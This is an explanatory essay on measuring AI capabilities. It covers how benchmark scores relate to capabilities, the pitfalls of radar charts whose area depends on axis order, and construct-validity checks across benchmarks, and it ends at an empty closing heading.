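# Capability measurement in AI evaluation, and how benchmark results become capability profiles

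## How does a capability differ from a benchmark score?

Capability measurement is the branch of AI evaluation that tries to establish what an AI system can do, such as write working code, translate Urdu or follow a legal argument. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of the evidence about their capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed marking method. Developers run new models on many benchmarks and often publish the results under the names of capabilities, sometimes on a radial chart with separate axes for capabilities such as "reasoning" and "coding".

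In the late 1980s, after years of disappointing results, the American defence research agency DARPA turned from ambitious projects in machine intelligence to benchmarks, which were narrow problems with public data and a held-back test set. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it is somewhat ironic that researchers now use benchmarks to support the kind of broad claims about intelligence that benchmarks were first meant to avoid.

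### From items to a score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. The MATH benchmark, for example, has 12,500 items, all problems from mathematics competitions. The evaluator puts each item into a prompt, collects the system's output and grades it. If the item has an answer key, the mark is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A poem or an essay has no key, so a human judge or another model must rate it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) advises against using a judge from the same model family as the system under test, because models tend to give higher ratings to output like their own. The benchmark score is the average mark, which is (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n for n items with marks s₁ to sₙ.

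Such an average supports one inference with very little theory. If the system has not trained on the items, and they are a large enough random sample from some population, then, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain, the law of large numbers makes the score a good estimate of how the system would do on further items from that population. But the law does not establish whether items like these amount to mathematics.

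A benchmark score depends on the choice of test items as well as on the model's capability. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) illustrates this with people who have no theory of heat and want to know how hot a cup of tea is. They dip in eight improvised indicators (marked glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands) and count how many react. Five do, so they report a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more of the indicators, but the result is not a temperature, and a different set of indicators would have given a different number. Similarly, a score of 62.5% on MATH would rise if easier problems replaced some of the current ones, with no change in the model.

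A benchmark score can be decent evidence of which of two systems is better, even if it is a poor measure of how good either one is. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, using the original method for collecting pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

### Performance, capability and propensity

Suppose a driver tried to park in the street outside her flat ten times last month and got the car in neatly on seven. That is her performance, meaning how well she did on those occasions, with those gaps, that weather and that car. Her capability is what she would reliably succeed at if she tried. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so the neighbours infer hers from the seven successes and three failures, and they will infer it better if they noticed how long the gaps were. Her propensity is how inclined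 she is to park in the street at all, given that there is a car park round the corner. If she always used the car park, she would leave no record of street parking, and she could be very good at it without the neighbours knowing.

Voudouris and colleagues treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, just as fragility is a disposition of a wine glass. A glass on the shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Capabilities and propensities differ in the kind of circumstance that makes the behaviour more or less likely. A capability shows in how success varies with the demands of a task, such as the length of the gap or, for a language model, the number of digits in a sum. A propensity shows in how behaviour varies with incentives, such as the price of the car park or whether a user gives a respectable-sounding reason for a harmful request.

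A system can give a wrong answer even when it is capable of giving the right one. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can assign staff to jobs in the best possible way but does it badly because it favours one gender. They also point out that more capability never hurts, whereas a tendency, or propensity, can be too strong or too weak. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, while the third is worth only $5. An overly cautious system would choose the first and a reckless one the third, even if both could do the arithmetic. In experiments with six families of models, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. However,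 the researchers deliberately built easy items to make the tendencies visible, and they expect other factors to dominate on most ordinary benchmarks.

### What it means for a machine to be able to do something

The phrase "if it tried" is easier to apply to drivers than to software. Harding and Sharadin address it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), where they argue that a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried.

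A single success does not show that a system has a capability. A program that picks fragments of text at random will eventually produce a correct proof, even though it cannot prove anything. Reliable success is not enough either. Suppose Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries and is nearly always right. He may have seen these same vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Language models have both memorised answers and relied on superficial cues. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect puzzles. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

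The word "tried" excludes such cases. Harding and Sharadin use it in a thin sense that doesn't imply the machine has a will. An output counts as an attempt at X when the best explanation of it is that it was directed at X. Their behavioural test for this is whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer 58 when 24 replaces 23, and should still answer 57 when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If an instruction before the question tells the model to reply 57 whatever comes next, the reply is correct but no longer changes with the numbers, so the model is repeating 57 rather than adding.

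An evaluator who follows this account tests the model under several prompts and settings, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and counts successes among the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one combination of prompt and settings. This procedure handles refusals well, because safety training that leads a model to decline requests for hate speech mostly reduces how often it tries. A clever prompt can therefore often bring the behaviour back.

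This account has difficulties, some of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. If safety training worked so perfectly that no prompt could make a model attempt a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment from the philosophy of action that could handle this case. The behavioural test is also of little use for a task like translation, where any change to the input matters. But for someone who has to put a number on a capability, the more pressing problem is that the account leaves open how reliably the system must succeed, on which cases, and with which tools.

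Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability depend on the capability, since with hate speech even one success may be a concern. Researchers have chosen conflicting thresholds. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a question counts as within a model's reach if the chance of a correct answer on one attempt exceeds a small value, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats any probability below about 0.023 as practically impossible, because that is roughly the highest success rate still plausible after 128 failures in a row, and calls a task feasible only if the probability is well above zero. So a question that a model gets right once in a hundred attempts can be within its capability on the first definition and beyond it on the second. Given a hundred attempts, that model has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)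 of answering correctly at least once, so the first definition suits someone who can easily check many answers, while the second suits someone who wants one answer now.

An average score doesn't show how reliably a model solves each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a worked example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that succeeds on 24 of the 40 attempts scores 60%. It might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it might solve nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four.

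Even "can add" doesn't specify which numbers, and a capability name like "reasoning" specifies almost nothing about which cases it covers. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities tied to a setting. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised, he is good at that job but still can't detect forgeries in general.

How to treat tools depends partly on what is being tested. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its bare mathematical function and treat everything around it as background conditions, a choice they admit is largely conventional. Voudouris and colleagues compare a deployed system to a fragile glass in a protective box, where the glass remains fragile but the glass and box together are not. Carro and colleagues say evaluators should record the model version, the interface, settings such as temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words),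 any tools, and the budget of text or queries. A configuration is a model together with its prompt, tools, reasoning effort and other settings during a test. Strictly speaking, every score belongs to a configuration, so crediting it to "the model" is already a generalisation.

### Competence and the conditions of the test

Cognitive scientists have faced a version of this problem since Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the distinction with one student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject and another who knows it well but fails from nerves. For machines, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which is close to what "capability" means here. They argue that AI researchers are quick to suspect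 that a good score overstates a model's competence, but slow to suspect that a poor score understates it.

A benchmark score can understate a model's capability because of how the test is given. A model asked which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", may do worse than its own probabilities for the two sentences would suggest, because judging grammar is a further task on top of using it. In another case, people had beaten language models at sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model can also solve a problem it previously failed when it is allowed to write out a longer chain of reasoning first.

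Blaming a failure on some skill other than the one being tested could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model must spot how one string of letters changes and apply the same change to another. Models that matched people on the ordinary alphabet did worse on a scrambled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did poorly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf would decide such cases by asking whether the failure arises in the parts of the system that produce its successes. This is reasonable but requires looking inside the model. More scores on the same puzzles would not help, because the two sides disagree about whether counting is part of analogy.

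### Capabilities as constructs

Capabilities such as analogy, reasoning and coding are constructs, qualities that researchers can't observe directly and instead define and estimate through their links with things they can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that people who hear that a model "reasons" expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well, including related strengths such as broad knowledge or a good memory. Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether a construct must exist as a real cause inside the system, and Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strong for language models. On any of these views, someone who attributes a capability to a model is claiming more than that it achieved a particular score.

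A claim about capability is an inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as a conclusion drawn from a measurement together with certain assumptions. For a mathematics benchmark, one must assume that the score holds for new items of the same kind, then for other mathematics benchmarks, then for mathematics as people ordinarily understand it. A claim about mathematical ability also needs some theory of what that ability is. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its users say it measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats it as the practical question of whether a benchmark is a reliable indicator of the capability one wants to measure. Even a sound claim about capability does not directly establish how well a model will work in practice. For legal work, *When benchmark inferences do not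 compose* (2026) distinguishes average benchmark performance from the probability of a defect after a lawyer's review and from the rate at which defects reach clients.

A capability profile is a set of estimates for one system, one for each of several capabilities. Each estimate is inferred from a benchmark score, so the first question is when a score justifies a claim about the named capability. Combining the estimates in one profile raises a second question, which is how they relate to each other. This includes whether "reasoning" and "mathematics" are two capabilities or one capability measured twice, and whether a 70 for one is comparable to a 70 for the other.

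## What do radial charts labelled as capabilities show?

Many papers show a capability profile as a radial chart, also called a radar or spider chart. It has one axis for each capability, all starting from the same centre. Each value is a point on its axis, with higher values further out, and straight lines join the points into a polygon. Such a chart can show any set of numbers on a common scale. In AI papers the numbers are usually benchmark scores, and only the axis labels present them as capabilities.

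### How an axis gets its label

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models handle long inputs, from about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to about a million. It includes two "capability radar charts" of 26 models, one for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and the other for inputs of up to a million. Seven of the nine axes stand for capabilities such as retrieval, reasoning, code and memory. The other two show scores on two benchmarks of realistic long-document tasks.

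The reasoning axis is based on 800 items from one benchmark, GraphWalks. Each item gives the model a list of arrows between points and asks it to name either the points a set number of steps from a starting point or all the points with an arrow into a particular one. The model's position on the axis is a weighted average of its mean scores at eight input lengths. Longer inputs count for more, so in the million-token chart the two longest lengths supply over 60% of the value.

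The question-answering axis is also based on 800 items. The model's task is to select, from a large collection of passages, the ones relevant to a question. Its score depends on which passages it lists, not on any answer it gives.

Huang and colleagues define their capabilities separately from the benchmarks and regard each benchmark as a replaceable stand-in. To support this, they left out one of the seven capabilities at a time and found that the overall ranking of the 26 models changed little, though one model moved six places. This is good evidence that no single axis dominates the ranking, but it doesn't show that a model would keep its position on the reasoning axis if another benchmark replaced GraphWalks.

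Axes can also come from topics within one benchmark. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), most of them from the technology company Alibaba, assembled 150 mathematics problems and sorted them into five subjects. Their radar plots, captioned "Subject-wise capability analysis", have one axis for each subject. Algebra has 71 problems, number theory 51, geometry 12, combinatorics 11 and probability 5. One more correct answer therefore moves a model 1.4 points outwards on the algebra axis and 20 points on the probability axis. The researchers warn about the small samples and explain elsewhere in the paper that they use the subject labels for analysis, not to pick out particular skills. But the plots don't show how many problems are behind each axis.

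One of these plots shows the percentage of correct answers, and the other shows a composite score that also grades the steps of each solution. The polygons of middling models are smaller in the second plot, especially on the combinatorics axis. Zheng and colleagues conclude that some of those models' correct answers come with brittle or badly formatted reasoning. They may be right, but the composite also deducts points when a solution has many more or fewer steps than the reference solution, and the combinatorics axis is based on only eleven problems, so the drop there is weak evidence about combinatorial reasoning.

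The axes of radial charts labelled as capabilities commonly show average accuracy on a selection of items from some domain or dataset. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the charts in AI papers this way and points out that such an average is not an ability. It also notes that behavioural scientists often use radial plots for profiles and that AI researchers adopted them more recently. These remarks come from the preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. The paper's own radial charts plot levels on scales of task difficulty instead.

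### Why the axes show averages

Evaluators usually run a benchmark as a whole, and its creators have already decided how to combine the marks into one score. Anyone drawing a capability profile therefore starts with a list of benchmark scores. The quickest way to turn that list into a profile is to replace each benchmark's name with the name of a capability.

A full run of ATLAS takes about 1.7 billion tokens for each model, so anyone comparing a new model with a dozen rivals has good reason to copy the rivals' published scores. Those scores are averages, and developers seldom publish the score on every item. Without the item scores, nobody outside can re-sort the items by difficulty or by the skills they require. The full record for the 26 models in ATLAS would have more than 167,000 item scores, while each chart needs only 234 numbers.

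Averages are also familiar. Most readers have taken tests at school and think they know what 78% means, whereas an estimate from a statistical model has to be explained before they can use it.

### One skill, two different scores

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, and all the items require the same skill. On a benchmark where 80% of the items are easy, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. On one where 80% are hard, it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%. If a radial chart labels the first score "mathematics" and the second "reasoning", the model appears 36 points weaker at reasoning, even though the gap comes entirely from the proportion of hard items.

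The proportion of easy to hard items can also change which of two models scores higher. A second model that solves 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones would score 72% on the mostly easy benchmark and 48% on the mostly hard one. The first model would then lead on "mathematics" by six points and trail on "reasoning" by six, and the two polygons would cross. This happens because the first model solves more of the easy items and the second solves more of the hard ones, but a reader would naturally conclude that the first is better at mathematics and the second at reasoning.

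Zhou and colleagues give a similar example with a real model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which averaged 62% on 3,785 items that mainly required knowledge of natural science. They note that repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times would bring the average below 40% without changing the model's knowledge of science.

Differences in scoring add to the problem. One ATLAS axis shows LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, so random guessing would score about 25. The retrieval axis requires an exact match, so guessing would score almost zero. A score of 25 is therefore no better than chance on LongBench-v2 but a modest achievement on retrieval, and the chart plots both at the same distance from the centre.

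Scores also vary more on some axes than on others. At the 128,000-token limit, the standard deviation across the 26 models is 28.6 points for retrieval and 8.9 for code. A ten-point gap is therefore small for retrieval but large for code. A chart is more likely to have a deep dent on the retrieval axis simply because scores vary more there.

Comparing two models along one axis is safer than comparing one model's scores across several, because both models have at least answered the same items. Even then, the result depends on the mix of items, as the crossing polygons show.

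### The case for the charts

Despite these problems, a profile of averages can show differences that one overall score hides. GPT-5.2 ranks fourth and Kimi-K2.6 twelfth on the overall ATLAS score at 128,000 tokens, yet Kimi-K2.6 scores 66 on the code axis and GPT-5.2 only 41. Someone choosing a model to work through a large collection of program files would want to know this, and also that Kimi-K2.6 scores just 36 on retrieval, in case the job involves finding details scattered through long documents. These scores describe results on particular benchmarks, but they are more useful for that choice than the overall ranking.

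Huang and colleagues recommend radar charts for comparing two models or a small group, but not for reading exact scores. Their example is a choice between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for inputs of up to a million tokens. They say a reader can see at a glance that Claude is slightly better at retrieval and reasoning, while Gemini is stronger on question answering and LongBench-v2. This advice is sensible, although both of their own charts overlay all 26 models.

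They add that such trade-offs are hard to extract from their leaderboard tables. This is because those tables combine the nine axes into three categories and an overall score. A table with a row for each axis would show the same trade-offs with exact values.

The circular layout also has advantages. CRAN's *Plotting radar plots for illustrating profiles*, a guide from the software archive for the statistical language R, points out that a flat horizontal axis makes most sense when its categories have a natural order, as months do. Retrieval, code and memory have no such order, so a designer loses less by bending the axis into a circle. Radial charts also have a reputation for being attractive, compact and memorable. If the shape is meaningful, these are real advantages in an announcement that people will look at for a few seconds.

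### Area depends on the order of the axes

The size of a polygon is a poor guide to the scores it represents, but people are likely to notice it when they compare polygons. Huang and colleagues, for example, write that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview "retain the largest profiles" at a million tokens.

Two neighbouring axes and the line joining their points form a triangle. If the values on those axes are a and b, and the angle between them is θ, the triangle's area is ½ × a × b × sin θ. The polygon is made of such triangles, one for each pair of neighbours. Borkowski, Wiliński and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Analysis of Synthetic Measures Based on Radar Charts*, give the total for n equally spaced axes:

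Area = ½ × sin(360°/n) × (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙx₁)

The area of the polygon on a radial chart depends on the order of the axes, because each value is multiplied by its neighbours' values. For example, a model might score 90 on three of six axes and 30 on the other three. In the order 90, 30, 90, 30, 90, 30, each product is 2,700 and the sum is 16,200. In the order 90, 90, 90, 30, 30, 30, the sum is 23,400, so the second polygon encloses 44% more area than the first even though both describe the same model.

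The average score is 60 in either order. A different model that scores 60 on every axis has a sum of 21,600, so its polygon is bigger than the uneven model's if the designer alternates the high and low axes, and smaller if the designer groups them. The designer may not intend to mislead. Designers often put related benchmarks side by side, which tends to place a model's high scores next to each other and so enlarges its polygon.

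Zeros make the effect more extreme. Scores of 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0 enclose no area, but the same scores in the order 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 fill a third of the full hexagon. Borkowski and colleagues also compare two objects on five axes, one scoring 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and the other 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The first object is better on one axis and equal on the rest, but the areas are identical because the higher score lies between two zeros.

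The area of the polygon also exaggerates differences in scores. A model that scores 80 on every axis has a polygon with four times the area of one for a model that scores 40, though its scores are only twice as high. Improving every score by 10% increases the area by 21%.

Borkowski and colleagues propose a fix for people who want to use area as an index. They divide the polygon's area by that of the full polygon and take the square root, so that doubling every value doubles the index rather than quadrupling it. They repeat this for every possible order of the axes and report the average, largest or smallest value. The result no longer depends on the order chosen for the chart, but nobody can read it off the chart. Nine axes, as in ATLAS, can be arranged in 20,160 ways, not counting rotations and mirror images. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators*,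 a comment published in *Social Indicators Research* in January 2026, grants that radar plots are an attractive way to display several criteria but argues against building an index from their area.

Another problem is that adding a model to a chart can change which of the others has the larger polygon, if designers stretch each axis until the best model on it reaches the rim. Suppose model A scores 90, 40 and 40 on three axes, and model B scores 60, 50 and 50. After stretching, A is at 100, 80 and 80 and B is at about 67, 100 and 100, so B's polygon is about 4% larger. If the designer then adds model C, which scores 50, 100 and 100, C sets the new maximum on two axes. A moves to 100, 40 and 40 and B to about 67, 50 and 50, so A's polygon is now about 5% larger, although neither model's original scores have changed. A fixed scale from 0 to 100 avoids this problem.

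The lines of the polygon can mislead too, because a point halfway along the edge between "code" and "memory" does not correspond to any test. On a graph of temperature over a day, by contrast, each point on the line between noon and one o'clock corresponds to a time when somebody could have measured the temperature.

### How accurately people read them

Experiments with human readers mostly favour straight axes over circular ones. *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022) tested people from three fields on vertical charts, horizontal charts and two circular designs. All three groups were less accurate on the circular designs, by between 7.5% and 13.7%. The reader's background also mattered more on these designs, which is a drawback for charts meant for the general public. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups on vertical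 charts, but on radial charts the strongest group was 15.6% more accurate than the weakest.

Waldner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Radial and Linear Charts for Visualizing Daily Patterns*, tested both kinds of chart on hourly data, which should suit a circle. They showed 92 people recruited online the number of traffic accidents on Staten Island in each hour of the day, using ordinary bar charts and rose charts, in which the bars fan out from a centre. Across all the tasks, people read a plain bar chart of the 24 hours most accurately and quickly, and they liked it best. One rose chart imitated two clock faces, for morning and afternoon, but people's long practice with clocks didn't help as the researchers had expected.

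Hours are cyclical and capabilities are not, so this result counts against using a circular layout for capabilities. However, Waldner and colleagues tested separate bars arranged around a centre, not polygons. *Off the Radar* reports an experiment comparing the radar chart, which draws a polygon, with two other radial designs. The radar chart was the least effective and the least liked, while the performance of the other two depended on the task. The polygon therefore seems to have disadvantages beyond those of a circular layout.

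Participants' comments in *It's a Wrap! Visualisations that Wrap Around Cylindrical, Toroidal, or Spherical Topologies* (2022) suggest one reason. One person preferred bar charts because "all the bars are at the same level", and another reported turning their head to see the circular charts better. But others liked the circle's more panoramic view, and Waldner and colleagues cite earlier work in which people compared proportions as well on radial charts as on linear ones.

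None of these experiments used language model scores, so their figures do not translate directly into errors about AI. Still, two descriptions in the ATLAS paper suggest that even a chart's makers can misjudge it. Huang and colleagues describe the million-token polygon of one model, GLM-4.7, as a thin sliver, with nearly every axis near zero except for modest scores on code and aggregation (combining facts scattered through a text). But on their leaderboard, the same model averages 33 on the two benchmarks of realistic tasks, which are also axes of the chart. They also call Claude's edge over Gemini on retrieval and reasoning "slight", but the leaderboard has Claude 11 points ahead on average over retrieval, reasoning and aggregation. Most of that lead may be in aggregation, or the 26 overlapping polygons may make the gap look smaller than it is.

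### Bars, dot plots and tables

All the bars in a bar chart start from the same line, so readers compare their lengths. Waldner and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that people judge position and length more accurately than area and angle. Bars work well for one or two models, but three models and nine capabilities require 27 bars, and following one model across the groups takes some effort.

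A dot plot shows that many values more clearly. Each capability has its own row with a scale from 0 to 100, and each model has a dot on that row. Three models and nine capabilities need only nine rows, with room for a margin of error around each dot. Because capabilities have no natural order, the designer can sort the rows, for example from the largest gap between two models to the smallest, which puts the most important differences at the top. Reordering the rows changes none of the lengths or distances that a reader compares, whereas reordering the axes of a radial chart changes the whole polygon.

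Some designers want to keep the circular layout. Nightingale's *The Stellar Chart*, an article on chart design, warns that overlaid polygons are usually crowded and unreadable, and suggests drawing a separate small chart for each case, with the same categories and scale. Significance's *Off the Radar*, a magazine article that shares its title with the experiment, recommends replacing the polygon with columns or with thin lines that end in dots. It acknowledges that readers may contrast categories that lie opposite each other if the number of categories is even, and that some people mistake the lines and dots for a network diagram. Both articles also offer the ordinary bar chart as an alternative.

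A table is best for exact values. The one below gives three models' category scores from Huang and colleagues' leaderboards, rounded to whole numbers. "Basic" covers retrieval, aggregation and reasoning. "Applied" covers question answering, code, memory and learning from examples in the input.

| Model | Basic, to 128,000 tokens | Basic, to a million | Applied, to 128,000 tokens | Applied, to a million | Realistic tasks, to 128,000 tokens | Realistic tasks, to a million |
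|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 77 | 73 | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86 | 66 | 75 | 66 | 73 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 59 | 64 | 48 | 73 | 73 |

On the basic tasks, the three models are within three points of each other up to 128,000 tokens and 18 points apart up to a million. The last two columns are the same for both lengths because Huang and colleagues ran the realistic-task benchmarks once, at their original lengths, and used those scores in both charts. On the million-token chart, these two scores stay the same while the other scores fall, so a model can appear to have kept its skill at realistic tasks and lost the rest. They describe the million-token polygon of another model, GLM-5.1, as lopsided, with high scores on the realistic tasks but weak retrieval and question answering. Part of that lopsidedness comes from combining the fixed realistic-task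 scores with scores that take account of length.

Huang and colleagues also show all 26 models in a heatmap, a grid in which colour stands for the size of each number. Each number is the percentage of its score that a model loses when the limit rises from 128,000 tokens to a million. Scores fall most on retrieval and question answering and much less on code, a pattern that would be hard to see in a large table or in 26 polygons.

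A better display makes the scores easier to read but does not change them. In the example of easy and hard items, a dot plot would still show the same skill as 78 in one row and 42 in another.

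## Does a benchmark test the capability it is named after?

A benchmark score is good evidence about reasoning only if the test meets three conditions. The items must require reasoning that ranges from easy to hard, so that better reasoners score higher. Success must not depend on other capabilities, such as knowing chemistry or searching a very long passage. Models must also be unable to earn marks in other ways, such as by remembering the answers.

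A benchmark that meets the first condition has sensitivity, and one that meets the second has specificity. An arithmetic test of single-digit sums lacks sensitivity, because someone competent at arithmetic and someone brilliant at it would both score 100%. An arithmetic test written in Latin lacks specificity, because a low score might only show poor Latin.

### Rating what the items require

Zhou and colleagues checked both conditions on 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each of 16,108 items on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of various fields, and two other things that make an item harder: how unusual it is and how long it takes.

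The researchers counted a benchmark as sensitive to a capability if its items averaged at least 2 on that scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. A benchmark with equal numbers of items at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 would pass, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. A benchmark with every item at level 3 would fail, because it could show only whether a model succeeds at that level. The researchers counted a benchmark as specific if its items averaged below 2 on every scale it did not claim to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks had both high sensitivity and high specificity.

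One of them, a set of civil service exam questions, is presented as a test of logical reasoning. It failed the sensitivity test for logic but passed for knowledge of applied science and social science. According to Zhou and colleagues, its questions also require considerable competence on every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. GPT-4o scored 73.5% on it, but that score alone can't show whether the model lost marks because of weak logic or gaps in knowledge.

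TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA are supposed to test reasoning about time, but they cover only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill. GPT-4o already scored 98.8% on TimeDial, so a much better model could gain at most 1.2 points.

Ratings of this kind can also explain puzzling scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, scored 61.8% on the easy version of the mathematics benchmark OlymMATH, 13.3% on the hard version and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The easy OlymMATH and GPQA scores are similar but probably have different causes, because GPQA requires less reasoning than easy OlymMATH but much more knowledge of science. The two versions of OlymMATH differ mainly in how much reasoning they require, so the drop between them is much better evidence about the limits of the model's reasoning than its GPQA score is.

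The ADeLe Team, which did this work, later gave 14 of the benchmarks a validity percentage in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*. In the table below, "measured" means the benchmark passed the sensitivity test on a scale.

| Benchmark | Scales claimed and measured | Claimed only | Measured only | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
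| ChemLLMBench | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 5 | 0 | 17% |
| Math | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| Nine others | 0 | 1 to 4 | 1 or 2 | 0% |

The team gives no formula, but every percentage equals the number of scales both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed or measured. For SciBench this is 2 out of 5. The other six of the 20 benchmarks did not pass the sensitivity test on any scale, so they would score 0% too.

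These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers translated the capabilities each benchmark is said to measure into their own scales. MMLU-Pro is presented as a test of knowledge and reasoning, which they turned into five knowledge scales and one reasoning scale. If they had counted knowledge as a single scale, and MMLU-Pro had passed it, the result would have been 1 out of 2, or 50%.

The percentages also depend on the cut-offs and on averaging over the whole benchmark. Suppose a fifth of the items require level 4 knowledge of history and the rest require none. The average for history is then only 0.8, so the benchmark fails on history even though those items might make a decent history test. A benchmark with a figure of 0% may therefore still contain items that require the named capability. The figure is better read as a warning against using the overall score to measure that capability.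 Zhou and colleagues suggest instead picking suitable items from several benchmarks, which their ratings make possible.

### Comparing the rankings that benchmarks produce

Researchers can also check a test by comparing its results with those of other tests. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same capability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different capabilities. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a method for checking both.

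Suppose five models take two mathematics tests and one reading test, and finish in these positions:

| Model | Mathematics A | Mathematics B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The mathematics rankings differ only in the order of P and Q, so their correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The reading test has a correlation of 0.3 with Mathematics A and 0.1 with Mathematics B. This is the pattern one would hope for, although five models are far too few to rule out luck. If all three correlations were 0.9, the mathematics tests might consist of wordy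 problems that mostly test reading.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later dropped because of technical problems or because the models' scores were too close together. Except for summarisation, rankings on benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks of the same capability.

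They also tried to predict individual answers, using either one ability estimate for a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate estimates raised the AUC by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning tests. The method can detect a clear difference, since the gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

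Desai and colleagues found that a shared marking format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept in their names did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Benchmarks marked by a language model agreed especially closely with one another. Agreement between two mathematics tests is therefore stronger evidence that they measure mathematical ability if only one of them is multiple choice.

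Some benchmarks seem to have the wrong label. BBQ is labeled a test of social bias. A model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy also agrees more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

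High correlations between tests do not prove that they require the same capability. Among pupils aged five to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a large new model tends to beat a small old one at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general effect. Their results show that these models' scores cannot be used to separate reasoning from knowledge. This is a serious problem for a profile with an axis for each, but reasoning and knowledge may still be different.

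### How often benchmark makers check

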